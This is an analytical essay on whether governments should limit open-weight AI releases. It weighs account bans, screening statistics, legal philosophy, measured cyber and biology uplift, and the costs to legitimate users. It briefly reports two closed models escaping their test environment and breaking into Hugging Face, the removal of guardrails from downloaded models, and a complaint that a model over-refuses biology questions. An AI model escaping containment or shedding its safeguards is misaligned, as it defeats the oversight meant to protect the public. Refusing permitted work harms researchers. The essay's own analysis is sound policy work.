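Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, including those of people who broke the terms of service or signed up from countries the company doesn't serve. Users filed about 52,000 appeals in those months, and the company reversed about 1,700 bans, roughly 3 percent of the number appealed. This low rate may mean that most of the bans were right or that reviewers rarely changed their minds. The low cancellation rate for West Bank detention orders is ambiguous in the same way.

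Detailed evidence is much rarer. Anthropic later studied the techniques of users it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and had enough detail to assess 832 accounts thoroughly. Banning a user involves more individual review than any release limit would, but far less than a trial.

### Where accounts mislead

People who want to misuse a model exploit the fact that one user can open many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accuses Alibaba of using nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, opened with disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards, to copy Claude's abilities. When Anthropic banned these accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges in this campaign between May and July 2026.

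Sometimes the account holder is a victim. Criminals whom Anthropic links to the ShinyHunters extortion group stole a customer's API key, the code that lets the customer's software use the model, and used it to attack other organisations for about three weeks. Anyone judging by the account alone would have blamed the key's owner.

Other misuse doesn't show in any single conversation. The operators of a network of fake dating apps had Claude play made-up singles, who sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The operators' instructions to the model looked like those of an ordinary role-playing service. Anthropic found that the deception wasn't visible in any single exchange, so a reviewer who read a few would probably have let the account continue.

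Even a provider that can read a user's messages can misjudge what that user will do. In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). OpenAI had closed her account eight months earlier. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president for global policy, wrote in a letter to the Canadian government that an automated system had detected the account and sent it to human reviewers. They saw no "credible and imminent planning" and did not refer the case to the police. OpenAI found her second account only after her name became public. It has since made its criteria more flexible and says it would now report the first account, though nobody can know whether a report would have prevented the killings.

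Account controls and model safeguards still help by making misuse slower and more expensive and giving a provider more chances to notice it. Anthropic says that the Chinese firm Z.ai tried to extract the cyber skills of Claude Fable but gave up when the model's safeguards spoiled the results, and that its staff then turned to models they thought had weaker protection.

### After the download

Once the weights are public, what anyone can do about a suspect depends on where the suspect runs the model.

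| Step | Closed model | Open weights on a hosting company's servers | Open weights on the user's own hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| See the request | The provider can | The host can, if it keeps records | Only the user can |
| Investigate | The provider compares conversations, payments and linked accounts | The host can do the same for its own customers | Police can examine the machine once they have a suspect |
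| Refuse a request | The provider's guardrails apply | The host can add its own filters | The user can remove the guardrails |
| Cut off access | The provider closes the account | The host closes the account, but the user can go elsewhere | Nobody can |
| Report the user | The provider can | The host can | A victim or witness can, usually after the harm |
| Correct the model | The provider changes it for everyone | The host changes its own copy | The user decides |

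Once weights are public, a developer has few options. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* notes that halting downloads can still slow a model's spread, and that publishing a safer replacement can make the harmful version obsolete sooner. Developers can also mark the weights so that investigators can recognise a copy later. The institute, a government body, compares this to fingerprints in criminal forensics. Like fingerprints, the marks can help investigators after a crime but don't reveal who is planning one. *Watermarks*, hidden marks in what a model produces, have the same limitation. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, which opposes restricting access, accepts that watermarks can't prevent misuse and that sophisticated attackers frequently get around them.

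Some developers now publish models with guardrails designed to survive tampering, but it remains uncertain how well these hold up against real attacks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A missing guardrail also does not prove bad intent. *Beyond the Binary* cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for something else.

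The middle column of the table matters a great deal for the largest models. Gupta points out in *Anthropic Finally Answered the Open Weights Letter* that Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, for Kimi K3. Few teams have that many, so most people who use K3 depend on a host that could monitor them. But a criminal group can look for a host that doesn't monitor its users, or rent accelerators and run the model itself. Smaller models need much less equipment.

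### Screening a million people

A government could try to leave a model available and screen the people who want it. Suppose it tests one million people, of whom one in 10,000 is dangerous, and the test flags 99 percent of dangerous people and clears 99 percent of harmless ones. These figures, like those in the calculations that follow, are illustrative.

- Of the 100 dangerous people, the test flags 99 and misses one.
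- Of the 999,900 harmless people, the test clears 989,901 and flags 9,999.

The government has flagged 10,098 people, and only 99 of them, or 0.98 percent, are dangerous. The test is very good, but harmless people so outnumber dangerous ones that even a low error rate produces far more false alarms than correct flags.

A second test would help if it were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the first test's. Applied to the people already flagged, it would leave about 98 dangerous people and 100 harmless ones. A third would leave about 97 dangerous people and one harmless one. A closed provider runs something like a second test when it passes a flagged account to an investigator, who can read the conversations. But each test needs new evidence, and someone who has only asked to download the weights has provided almost none. The screening would also have to cover everyone, since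 any approved person could pass the weights to others.

### Thomson on why the odds are not proof

The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson makes a similar calculation about a murder in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986). She imagines a witness who saw the killer and describes him as one-legged, left-handed, entirely bald and extremely tall. Only one man in ten million has all four features, and the defendant is one of them. In a world of a billion men, 100 would match, so these facts alone make it only 1 percent probable that the defendant did it.

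Thomson was more interested in cases where the probability is high. In one, Tice and Simonson separately shoot at Summers. Tice fires 95 pellets and Simonson fires five. A single pellet kills Summers, and nobody can tell whose gun it came from. There is a 95 percent chance that Tice killed him, yet most people would hesitate to convict Tice of murder on that basis. In another case, a taxi weaving across the road at night causes Mrs. Smith to crash. She couldn't see its colour, but six in ten of the cabs out that night belonged to Red Cab and the rest to Green Cab. A civil court needs only a probability above one half, but it still seems wrong to make Red Cab pay.

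Thomson argued that the case lacks evidence with the right causal connection to the defendant's guilt. If a witness thought the cab looked red, its being red would explain what the witness saw. If Red Cab had thrown a drunken party for its drivers that evening, the party would explain the accident. Red Cab's share of the taxis does nothing to explain the crash, and that share would have been the same if a Green Cab driver had caused it. A jury that relied on the share might reach the right verdict, but that would be "just luck for the jury", and Thomson thought it unjust to impose liability by luck.

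Her critics reply that an eyewitness can be less reliable than a good statistic. She agrees, but says her argument doesn't depend on reliability. She also allows some statistics to count, such as hiring figures that suggest an employer intends to discriminate, because the same intention would explain why it rejected a particular applicant. Courts go further than she does. *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts* points out that they treat purely statistical evidence as sufficient in lawsuits over toxic substances.

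Chat logs usually pass Thomson's test. If a man asks a model for help breaking into a particular hospital's network, his intention to attack it would explain the request. A download record fails the test, because the hospital and the attacker may both have downloaded the same file for their own reasons. Punishing a downloader because some percentage of downloaders are criminals would be as bad as convicting Tice, and much worse at any realistic percentage.

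Thomson's argument is about verdicts, however, and a release limit does not convict anybody. She also says that how sure one has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be compared with failing to act on something true. Criminal trials require a lot of certainty because imprisoning an innocent person is terrible. By the same reasoning, much less certainty is needed if a mistake would deprive a harmless user of one model among several and failing to act could lead to many deaths.

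### Schauer's defence of rules that sweep in the innocent

Frederick Schauer, a legal scholar, defended general rules even when they catch people who have done nothing wrong. Harvard Gazette's *Schauer* (2003) describes how American towns banned pit bulls in the 1980s after a series of attacks. Owners protested that their good-natured dogs were suffering for "the behavior of a vicious few", which is almost exactly the complaint about limits on open-weight models. Schauer answered that pit bulls were statistically more likely than other breeds to attack, which made it reasonable to single them out.

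The dog owners' slogan was that laws should deal with "deeds not breeds". Jason gives two replies in his review of Schauer's book (*Book Review of Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes*). First, testing every dog would be very expensive, and waiting for each to bite somebody would be worse. Second, an individual test also generalises. If a dog attacks a child-sized doll, the tester infers that it would attack a child, but the dog may just have been having a bad day.

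Schauer and Zeckhauser (2007), in *Regulation by generalization*, describe how American courts have wavered over such rules. New York once made it a crime to sell magazines without covers. Shops could return the covers of unsold copies for a refund if they destroyed the rest, so a coverless magazine on sale was nearly always a fraud. In 1961 the state's highest court struck the law down because some sellers might be innocent. In 1973 the US Supreme Court rejected a Connecticut rule that charged certain students higher tuition as permanent non-residents without letting them prove they were residents. Two years later the Court gave up the principle behind that decision. Almost every law draws an imprecise line. A responsible 15-year-old, for example, can't get a driving licence by proving that he is more careful than most adults.

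Schauer also distrusted the officials who would judge each case. "Generalization disempowers individual discretion when discretion is not to be trusted," he told the Harvard Gazette. This is a good argument against letting an agency decide who deserves a model, since the agency might favour companies with friends in government. A published threshold leaves less room for such favouritism. The evidence on secret detention files also suggests that individual review isn't always much protection.

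But Schauer defended only generalisations that the evidence supports, and he warned that people give too much weight to traits that are easy to see. Ethnicity may have some statistical value at an airport, he said, but officials may rely on it partly because it is easier to spot than a one-way ticket bought with cash. A model's country of origin is also easy to spot, while its capabilities take work to measure. Times Higher Education's *246 kinds of cheese, but just one way to eat it* (2005) repeats a question from Schauer's book about whether foreign countries may ban all English people from football games because England supporters are more often violent, and even someone who accepts that ban would want to see the figures on violence first.

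AI models are easier to regulate than dogs in one way. Every copy of a model has the same weights when the developer releases it, so a government can judge the model on its own capabilities by testing one copy. A town that wanted individual proof about pit bulls would have to test every dog, which would cost much more. However, the government can't test for differences among the model's users.

### When a release pays

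A government can decide about a release without knowing which users are dangerous. It needs an estimate of how many there are and what they would do. Let *b* be the benefit to each legitimate user, *h* the added harm done by each misuser, and *p* the share of users who are misusers. Averaged over all users, the benefit is *b*(1 − *p*) and the harm is *hp*. The release pays as long as

*b*(1 − *p*) > *hp*, or equivalently *p* < *b* / (*b* + *h*).

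If *b* is $100 and *h* is $1 million, the break-even share is 100 divided by 1,000,100, or 1 in 10,001.

Suppose the million people from the screening example all use the model. The 999,900 harmless users gain a total of $99.99 million, and the 100 dangerous ones do $100 million of harm. The harm exceeds the benefit by only $10,000. With one fewer misuser, the release would have a net benefit of almost $1 million.

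Both *h* and *b* count only the harm and benefit that the release adds. If misusers could do nine tenths of the damage with tools they already have, *h* falls to $100,000, and the benefits outweigh the harm as long as fewer than 1 in 1,001 users are misusers. If legitimate users have another model that is nearly as good, *b* might be only $10, and with *h* back at $1 million, the threshold falls to 1 in 100,001. The formula can therefore support either side, depending on the evidence about actual misuse and benefits.

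An average across users is a poor guide when one misuser could do nearly all the harm. Suppose a release brings $1 billion in total benefits but might lead to a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. The release breaks even if the probability of catastrophe is 0.1 percent ($1 billion divided by $1 trillion). Additional honest users change that threshold only by raising the total benefit. If there are 100 misusers, each with a separate chance of causing the catastrophe, a chance of about one in 100,000 apiece is enough to reach the threshold.

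This release has an expected net benefit of $500 million if the probability is 0.05 percent, but an expected net loss of $4 billion if it is 0.5 percent. No one can reliably tell which probability is right for an event that has never happened, so a government that wants to block a model can use the higher estimate and a company that wants to publish it can use the lower one.

### A decision without a finding of guilt

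This arithmetic doesn't involve accusing anyone or knowing who the misusers are, and defenders of release limits count that in its favour. *Punitive and preventive justice in an era of profiling* separates preventive measures that focus on people from those that focus on the possible instruments of crime. Limits on weights belong to the second group, and the government can publish its estimates for others to criticise, which it can't do with an informant's report. *A Consequentialist Framework for Prevention* claims more broadly that preventive coercion can be justified by its consequences alone, even against people who are not culpable.

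Objectors dislike the calculation for the same reason. People can avoid punishment under an ordinary criminal law by obeying it. A user who loses a model because of an estimate about strangers could have done nothing to keep it, and can't get it back through good behaviour. The calculation also has no obvious stopping point. If a week in detention did the equivalent of $5,000 of harm to each harmless person and stopped each dangerous one from doing $1 million of harm, detaining all 10,098 people flagged by the screening test would do about $50 million of harm and prevent $99 million, so the arithmetic alone would justify detaining 9,999 innocent people.

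Hardly anyone would accept that, so defenders of release limits need to explain why they would accept the same arithmetic for software. One reasonable explanation is that governments regularly weigh harms and benefits to decide which drugs and pesticides may be sold, without giving individual hearings to the buyers who lose out. Personal liberty has stronger protection because losing it damages nearly everything else in a person's life. This argument works for limits that deprive users of a convenient product. It is weaker for a user who has no good substitute, such as a hospital that can't legally send patient records to a closed provider, and it doesn't excuse a government that never produced an estimate.

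### The model, the host and the offender

Case-by-case judgement is still possible at three points, none of which involves assessing innocent users. The first is before release, when the model itself can be tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for testing the worst that people could do with a model, including by deliberately retraining it for harm. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) also focuses on what developers do before release, and proposes assessing types of attacker rather than named people. The developer can dispute a test result, so a finding about a model can be at least as fair as a finding about a person.

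Regulators can also hold a hosting company responsible for its own conduct. The company knows who pays it, can keep records, and may receive complaints about particular customers. If it ignores repeated warnings that a customer is running scams, a regulator can act against it and leave its competitors alone.

An offender can still be held responsible after the act, as with any other crime. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* notes that misuse is harder to trace with open-weight models, but criminals also leave evidence outside the model. According to Anthropic, one suspected ShinyHunters affiliate exposed the internet address of his own server and the access codes for several of his Telegram bots. Someone using downloaded weights could make the same mistakes, and police could use them to build a case that would satisfy Thomson.

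Prosecution works less well against people the police can't reach. Anthropic describes a hacking operation against Ukrainian and European officials that it links to Russian state espionage, and Russia is very unlikely to hand over its own spies. Prosecution also works badly when a first offence can be catastrophic. Fraud victims can sometimes recover part of their money through a trial, but if someone released a pathogen, the trial would begin after people had died.

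## What release limits prevent and what they cost legitimate users

Researchers have measured parts of the harm and benefit that go into the break-even calculation, but nobody has measured the share of users who misuse the models. Any firm claim that a release does more good than harm, or the reverse, therefore relies on a guess about that share.

### Recorded misuse

Sexual images of children are the best-documented harm from open models. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material online and works to get it removed, identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025, according to its *Harm without limits* (2026). That was 14 percent more than the year before, according to its *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026). The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443.

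Offenders prefer open models because they can run them on their own computers without moderation. Some dark-web forums ban members who use cloud services such as xAI's Grok Imagine, for fear that the company could trace them. The counts are less reliable because, according to IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, the video total depends partly on where the analysts look and what the public reports. The analysts also can't see what offenders keep offline or swap over encrypted networks, so the real amount is larger and nobody knows how fast it is growing.

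This evidence does little to support the limits now under discussion. The offenders use image and video generators that run on ordinary home computers, and training such a generator takes far less computation than the thresholds in the FRONTIER bill or the EU's AI Act. A ban on Kimi K3 would probably not prevent any of these images. A ban on every kind of open model would stop new generators, but offenders could keep using the ones they already have.

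Nobody appears to publish a count of frauds committed with open-weight models. The fake dating apps that Anthropic exposed ran on its own closed model, and the company found them because it could read the messages. A leak provides some evidence about open models. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) reports that researchers from the security firm Positive Technologies and ITMO University in Russia studied the source code of a darknet service that sold "unrestricted" AI for hacking. More than 4,000 people had registered and about 200 had paid. The product was an ordinary open model from the French company Mistral, with instructions to pose as an AI without limits, and it answered from public articles on computer security. The advertised virus generator didn't exist, and the main victims of the fraud were the aspiring hackers.

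Public reports of confirmed cyberattacks run on open weights are also hard to find. Two closed OpenAI models that had escaped their test environment broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, according to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026). In October, so many critical software flaws came to light at once that people called it "Black October". Lambert (2026) responded by reconsidering his support for open models in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*. But the flaws are evidence about open weights only if somebody knows which models found them, and closed models are better at finding flaws.

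There is more evidence about misuse of closed models than of open-weight ones because closed providers can monitor their users. Anthropic could study 832 malicious accounts because it had the logs, and nobody has such logs for downloaded weights. Outsiders can still count the modified models available. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found that in July the platform hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their guardrails removed. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) also mentions numerous models that people have fine-tuned for harmful tasks. Some people who download these models are criminals, and others want to write violent fiction without the model objecting. The total number of users is unknown, since one download can serve a company of thousands and one person can download fifty models.

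### How far open models trail closed ones

A criminal who wants help from AI can already use older open models, which do what he asks, or newer closed ones, which are more capable but may refuse or get him reported. Open models' lag behind closed ones is roughly how long a new ability is available only with guardrails.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on an index of general ability. On December 3, 2026, the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model was Amazon's Ergo, released two days before. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculates an average lag for 2026 on its own index.

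In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a separate estimate for hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Barry made another for Epoch AI in October, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Source | What it compares | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
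| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, American open models only | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | General ability | The best at each date | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking skills | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking skills | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Open models' lag in hacking was longer in 2025, when AISI put it at 6 to 10 months. It may still exceed the general lag, partly because some developers limit their open models' hacking ability. Moonshot removed cyber-related data from K3.1 Pro's training, and ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) quotes the company as not wanting to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights. All these figures measure the lag behind public models, but laboratories often have better unreleased ones, so open models trail the true frontier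 by more.

### Tests of help with cyberattacks

AISI tested models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. The tasks ranged from ones suited to a data analyst with no security training to ones that call for ten years of security experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. AISI also ran a longer exercise called The Last Ones, in which a model starts with a foothold in a simulated company network and must carry out a 32-step attack across about 20 machines. AISI estimates this would take a human expert 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was less than seven months older.

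Kimi K3 clearly outperformed GLM-5.2 when AISI tested it in July with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models did so six and seven times. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser, K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The best models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

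One success in ten may be enough for an attacker who can retry. At the estimated $46 per run for GLM-5.2, ten attempts would cost $460, though K3's price may differ. But the simulated network had no defenders, and nothing happened if the model set off an alarm.

The evaluators also switched off the outer safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability. Criminals can't do that, so they have to choose between a stronger model that may refuse and a weaker one that usually complies. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but refused none of ten tasks that involved building working exploits with no stated malicious purpose. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI got no refusals from it on offensive hacking or risky biology.

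For marginal risk, then, the best comparison for K3 is GLM-5.2, since both were free to download and had weak safeguards. The difference was six steps out of 32. That increase is real, but it also shows a weakness in judging each release by what it adds to the last one. Small increases can add up to a large one without any single release appearing dangerous.

None of these tests had a human control group. They show what the models can do in a laboratory, but nobody has measured how much more damage criminals do with the models than without them.

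### Tests of help with biological weapons

Biology has better experiments because researchers use control groups. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* explains that in a human uplift trial, some participants have a model and others don't, and the difference in their performance shows how much the model helped.

Trials that test planning on paper have found large effects. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants with only the internet averaged 25 percent, while those who also had Opus 4 averaged 63 percent.

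In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site asked 153 novices to do a series of laboratory tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic code. Of those with AI models, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. So few people finished in either group that the trial could not have detected a modest effect on completion.

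*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds the same split across the wider evidence. Models now give people a great deal of information and substantial help with design. The measured effect on a complete attack is low, uncertain and uneven across model generations, so knowing what to do is evidently not the main obstacle for beginners in the lab.

The Active Site result is less reassuring about current models because its participants used models from mid-2025. By Raschka's measure, anyone can now download a model as good as the best closed one of early September 2026. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory problems, which is where novices get stuck. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models did, though CAISI did not check whether the answers were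 right.

Developers sometimes judge marginal risk themselves. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes public and private biology tests on a model before its release and concludes that open publication is "unlikely to lead to additional risk of catastrophic outcomes". Meta was assessing its own model, but it was right to consider marginal risk before publishing it.

*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a 2025 post by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, estimates the harm from open models good enough to help amateurs make biological weapons. He guesses that they would cause around 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if only well-guarded closed models had that ability. Most of this comes from a small added chance, somewhat above 0.1 percent a year, of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed about 30 million people. A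 chance of exactly 0.1 percent would give 30,000 deaths a year, so reaching his total would take a chance of about a third of a percent, or some allowance for worse pandemics. He calls the estimate very uncertain, and it depends heavily on how many halfway competent bioterrorists there are, which no one has counted.

### Would a limit reach the people who misuse models?

Critics of release limits say that criminals would ignore the limits and only law-abiding companies would obey them. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, compares this argument in Tech Policy Press to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. He writes that governments around the world banned guns anyway and that the public is much safer for it.

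MacCarthy argues that most people who misuse a model depend on other companies' services. They download the weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run the model on servers owned by Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can bind all four companies. A banned model would move to the dark web, where ordinary users would not look for it. He would ban only models that had failed a safety assessment.

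The gun comparison makes his case look stronger than it is in one way, because police can seize a gun and nobody can copy it, whereas a single surviving copy of the weights can be copied worldwide. But unlike a gun, the largest models need other equipment to work. Someone with a stolen copy of Kimi K3 still needs dozens of specialised chips. Bans on pirated films and child abuse images, which he also mentions, are closer parallels. They haven't eliminated either, but they have kept both out of legitimate shops.

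Hugging Face offers some evidence on whether hosts would cooperate with release limits. According to Stokel-Walker, it removed one model that its maker had marketed for cyberattacks, while thousands of others without guardrails stayed up. The platform can evidently take a model down, but it doesn't search very hard for such models unless somebody makes it.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that misuse of the largest open models is concentrated among well-resourced actors, who can afford the equipment and expertise. A ban on hosting would barely affect a foreign intelligence service with its own chips, but it might make an amateur who rents computing power with a credit card give up. The ban would therefore be more useful against biological attacks, where the new danger comes from amateurs, than against hacking, where skilled groups do much of the damage.

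Amodei's remark that attackers are rarely legitimate American businesses is a strong objection to a ban that covers only *use*. He wrote in Anthropic's reply to the industry letter that such a ban "does nothing to address this risk". MacCarthy's ban would apply to suppliers, and some attackers need suppliers, so he and Amodei can both be right.

Neither kind of ban would stop a company in Beijing from publishing weights on a Chinese website. MacCarthy proposes cooperating with China, and would encourage it by making safety testing a condition of selling in the American market. *The Open-Weight Paradox* predicts that without approved alternatives, users would shift to smugglers, offshore providers and unapproved tools. Its evidence comes from related cases. American prosecutors broke up a ring that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted chips, and 69 percent of 302 cybersecurity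 leaders in a Gartner survey knew or suspected that staff were using prohibited AI services. The survey is weak evidence about terrorists, but it does suggest that people would evade an unpopular ban on useful software.

### The case for waiting

The blogger Scott Alexander would generally wait until the danger became apparent before pushing for limits on open-weight models. He argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that the public hates preparing for a disaster and overreacts after one, so an early campaign would use up political goodwill and fail anyway. He would support one only where the first serious harm would come too late to act on. He doesn't think hacking meets this condition, because he expects criminals to do billions of dollars of damage and the government to step in long before the internet collapsed.

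Bioterrorism worries him more, but he notes that most bioterrorists are bad at it. The median attack listed on Wikipedia killed nobody. He reasons that AI will make such attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly, and that two deaths from poisoned letters would be enough to bring on a ban. The best counterargument, which he grants, is that attacks are so rare and AI is improving so fast that nobody might try one between those two points.

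Another problem with waiting is that a ban can only stop future releases. Every model published before the first attack would stay in circulation, including any far more capable than the one the attacker used. The authorities would also have to recognise that AI had helped, and if the attacker ran the model at home, there might be no log of its use. *Beyond the Binary* cautions that the absence of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center have tried to learn some of the lessons in advance, and their *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* makes nine predictions about how such an attack may happen.

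Alexander's argument is fairly strong for hacking, where damage builds up gradually and companies can recover from most of it. For biology, it relies on an early attack that is small, obvious and well timed.

Waiting could also leave legitimate users with a broader limit. Alexander expects the government to "go into panic mode and ban everything". Such a ban would cover harmless models along with dangerous ones, and it would be driven by anger at a crime that its targets didn't commit. That would be much closer to collective punishment than a capability threshold that Congress passed beforehand. People who object to collective punishment therefore have a reason to prefer a narrow rule now.

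### Attackers and defenders

Microsoft argues in its letter that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of similar strength. This argument has some merit in cybersecurity. Hugging Face could analyse the July break-in only with an open model, after closed models had refused much of the work. Moonshot adds that open models let more organisations check their own software, including neglected old systems.

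A defender has to find a flaw, fix it and get everyone to install the fix, while an attacker needs only one machine that hasn't been updated. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, said in November that frontier capability was now available to anyone "with no guardrails", according to Stokel-Walker. CrowdStrike had signed the letter in favour of open weights, but it also sells protection against hackers, so both its support for open weights and Kurtz's warning may help its business.

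The lag between open and closed models gives cyber defenders what AISI calls preparation time. People with access to the best closed models can find and repair flaws before unguarded models become able to exploit them. This works only if closed providers let defenders use their models for defensive work, which they didn't in Hugging Face's case. As long as open models trail by several months, the harm and help in cybersecurity look roughly comparable, and the evidence doesn't clearly favour either side.

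Biology differs from cybersecurity because human immune systems can't be updated like software. Amodei fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years even if it went as well as the American programme that produced the COVID-19 vaccines. The industry letter makes no specific argument about biology, and its passage on defenders is about cybersecurity.

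Openness has some value for biological defence. Vaccine researchers use AI, and Alexander complains that Claude Fable is quick to refuse questions about biology. But most of these researchers work for institutions that a closed provider could identify and approve. An amateur with a pathogen would gain more from an unguarded model than these researchers would. Amodei wants tests before release to settle the matter, which is reasonable, although he has a commercial interest because his company sells closed models.

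### What legitimate users would lose

Many claims about the benefits of open weights come from companies that earn money from them. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and in 2026 it announced that it would buy Hugging Face, which hosts them. Microsoft and Amazon rent out servers. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI startups, which save money when good models are free. All of them signed the letter. Closed laboratories have the opposite interest, since customers who can download a model may stop paying for theirs. Anthropic would gain customers from a ban, though it says it opposes one. Independent figures are scarce, and *Beyond the Binary* found so few studies of what open-weight models add to the economy that it relied on estimates for open science and open-source software in general.

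Usage is easier to measure. In a developer survey in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), 79 percent of respondents used open models and 71 percent used closed ones. Half used both, and 29 percent used only open models. Mozilla campaigns for openness and signed the letter too, but it also published results less favorable to open models. Open models reach production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, and only 12 percent of respondents reported no major challenges. Infrastructure costs were the most common complaint.

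Mozilla also cites traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. In August 2026, eight of its ten most used models had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. These figures exclude customers who go straight to OpenAI or Anthropic, so open models have a smaller share of the whole market. Still, people seem to use them for serious work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, say that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, but that Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 can handle many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic rich.

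#### Price

AISI's hacking tests include a price comparison between closed and open-weight models, and AISI sells neither. On tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and the open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In a second pairing, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents. These figures use list prices from July, and DeepSeek raised its output price in August by a factor of up to 4.6. Even if the entire bill rose that much, a task would cost about $1.29, roughly a tenth of the closed model's price. For a company that runs millions of tasks, that gap can decide whether a product is viable.

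#### Privacy and control

An organisation that runs a model on its own machines doesn't send its data to anyone. AISI adds that the provider can't change or withdraw the model either. Customers of Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had no such protection in June, when an American export order led Anthropic to switch off both models worldwide.

Some uses need a local model because they can't depend on a network connection. Brookings gives the example of a search-and-rescue drone, which can't wait for a distant server to reply or stop working when the connection drops. Mozilla's chief technology officer describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on the phone, without a signal. Models like these are tiny, so a rule aimed at the most capable systems would not affect them, though a ban on all open models would.

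The need to keep data confidential is a weaker argument for open weights than it used to be. Mozilla concedes that closed providers now offer packages that comply with HIPAA, the American law on medical privacy, and promise not to retain data. An American hospital can therefore often use a closed model lawfully. A hospital in a country that forbids sending records abroad may not have that choice.

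#### Safety research

Researchers who study what happens inside a model need its weights, and some of AISI's own work depends on having them. Greenblatt would not campaign against the open-weight releases that he expects to kill many people, because he thinks open models reduce the chance of an AI takeover, which he puts at roughly 30 percent. In his view, they do this by helping outside researchers and by making the public more aware of what AI can do. He doesn't campaign for the releases either, because he expects so many deaths and considers the gain uncertain.

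One reader replied that safety researchers had hardly used the full-size DeepSeek models and mostly used versions small enough to run on modest equipment. If so, a limit on the largest models would hinder this research much less than Greenblatt assumes. He answered that researchers do use somewhat bigger models and will increasingly do so.

Other sciences have a related problem. *Open Science, Closed Models* (2026) points out that researchers can publish all their data and code while nobody can download or rerun the model their analysis depends on. If the provider retires that model, other scientists can't repeat the result.

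#### Poorer countries

Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of them offer the chips AI needs, according to research cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. The United States has about three quarters of the world's capacity in large AI clusters, and China has another 15 percent. A country without such equipment can't train an advanced model, but it can download a small one, adapt it to a local language and run it on ordinary servers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes open weights as critical for letting most of the world take part in AI development.

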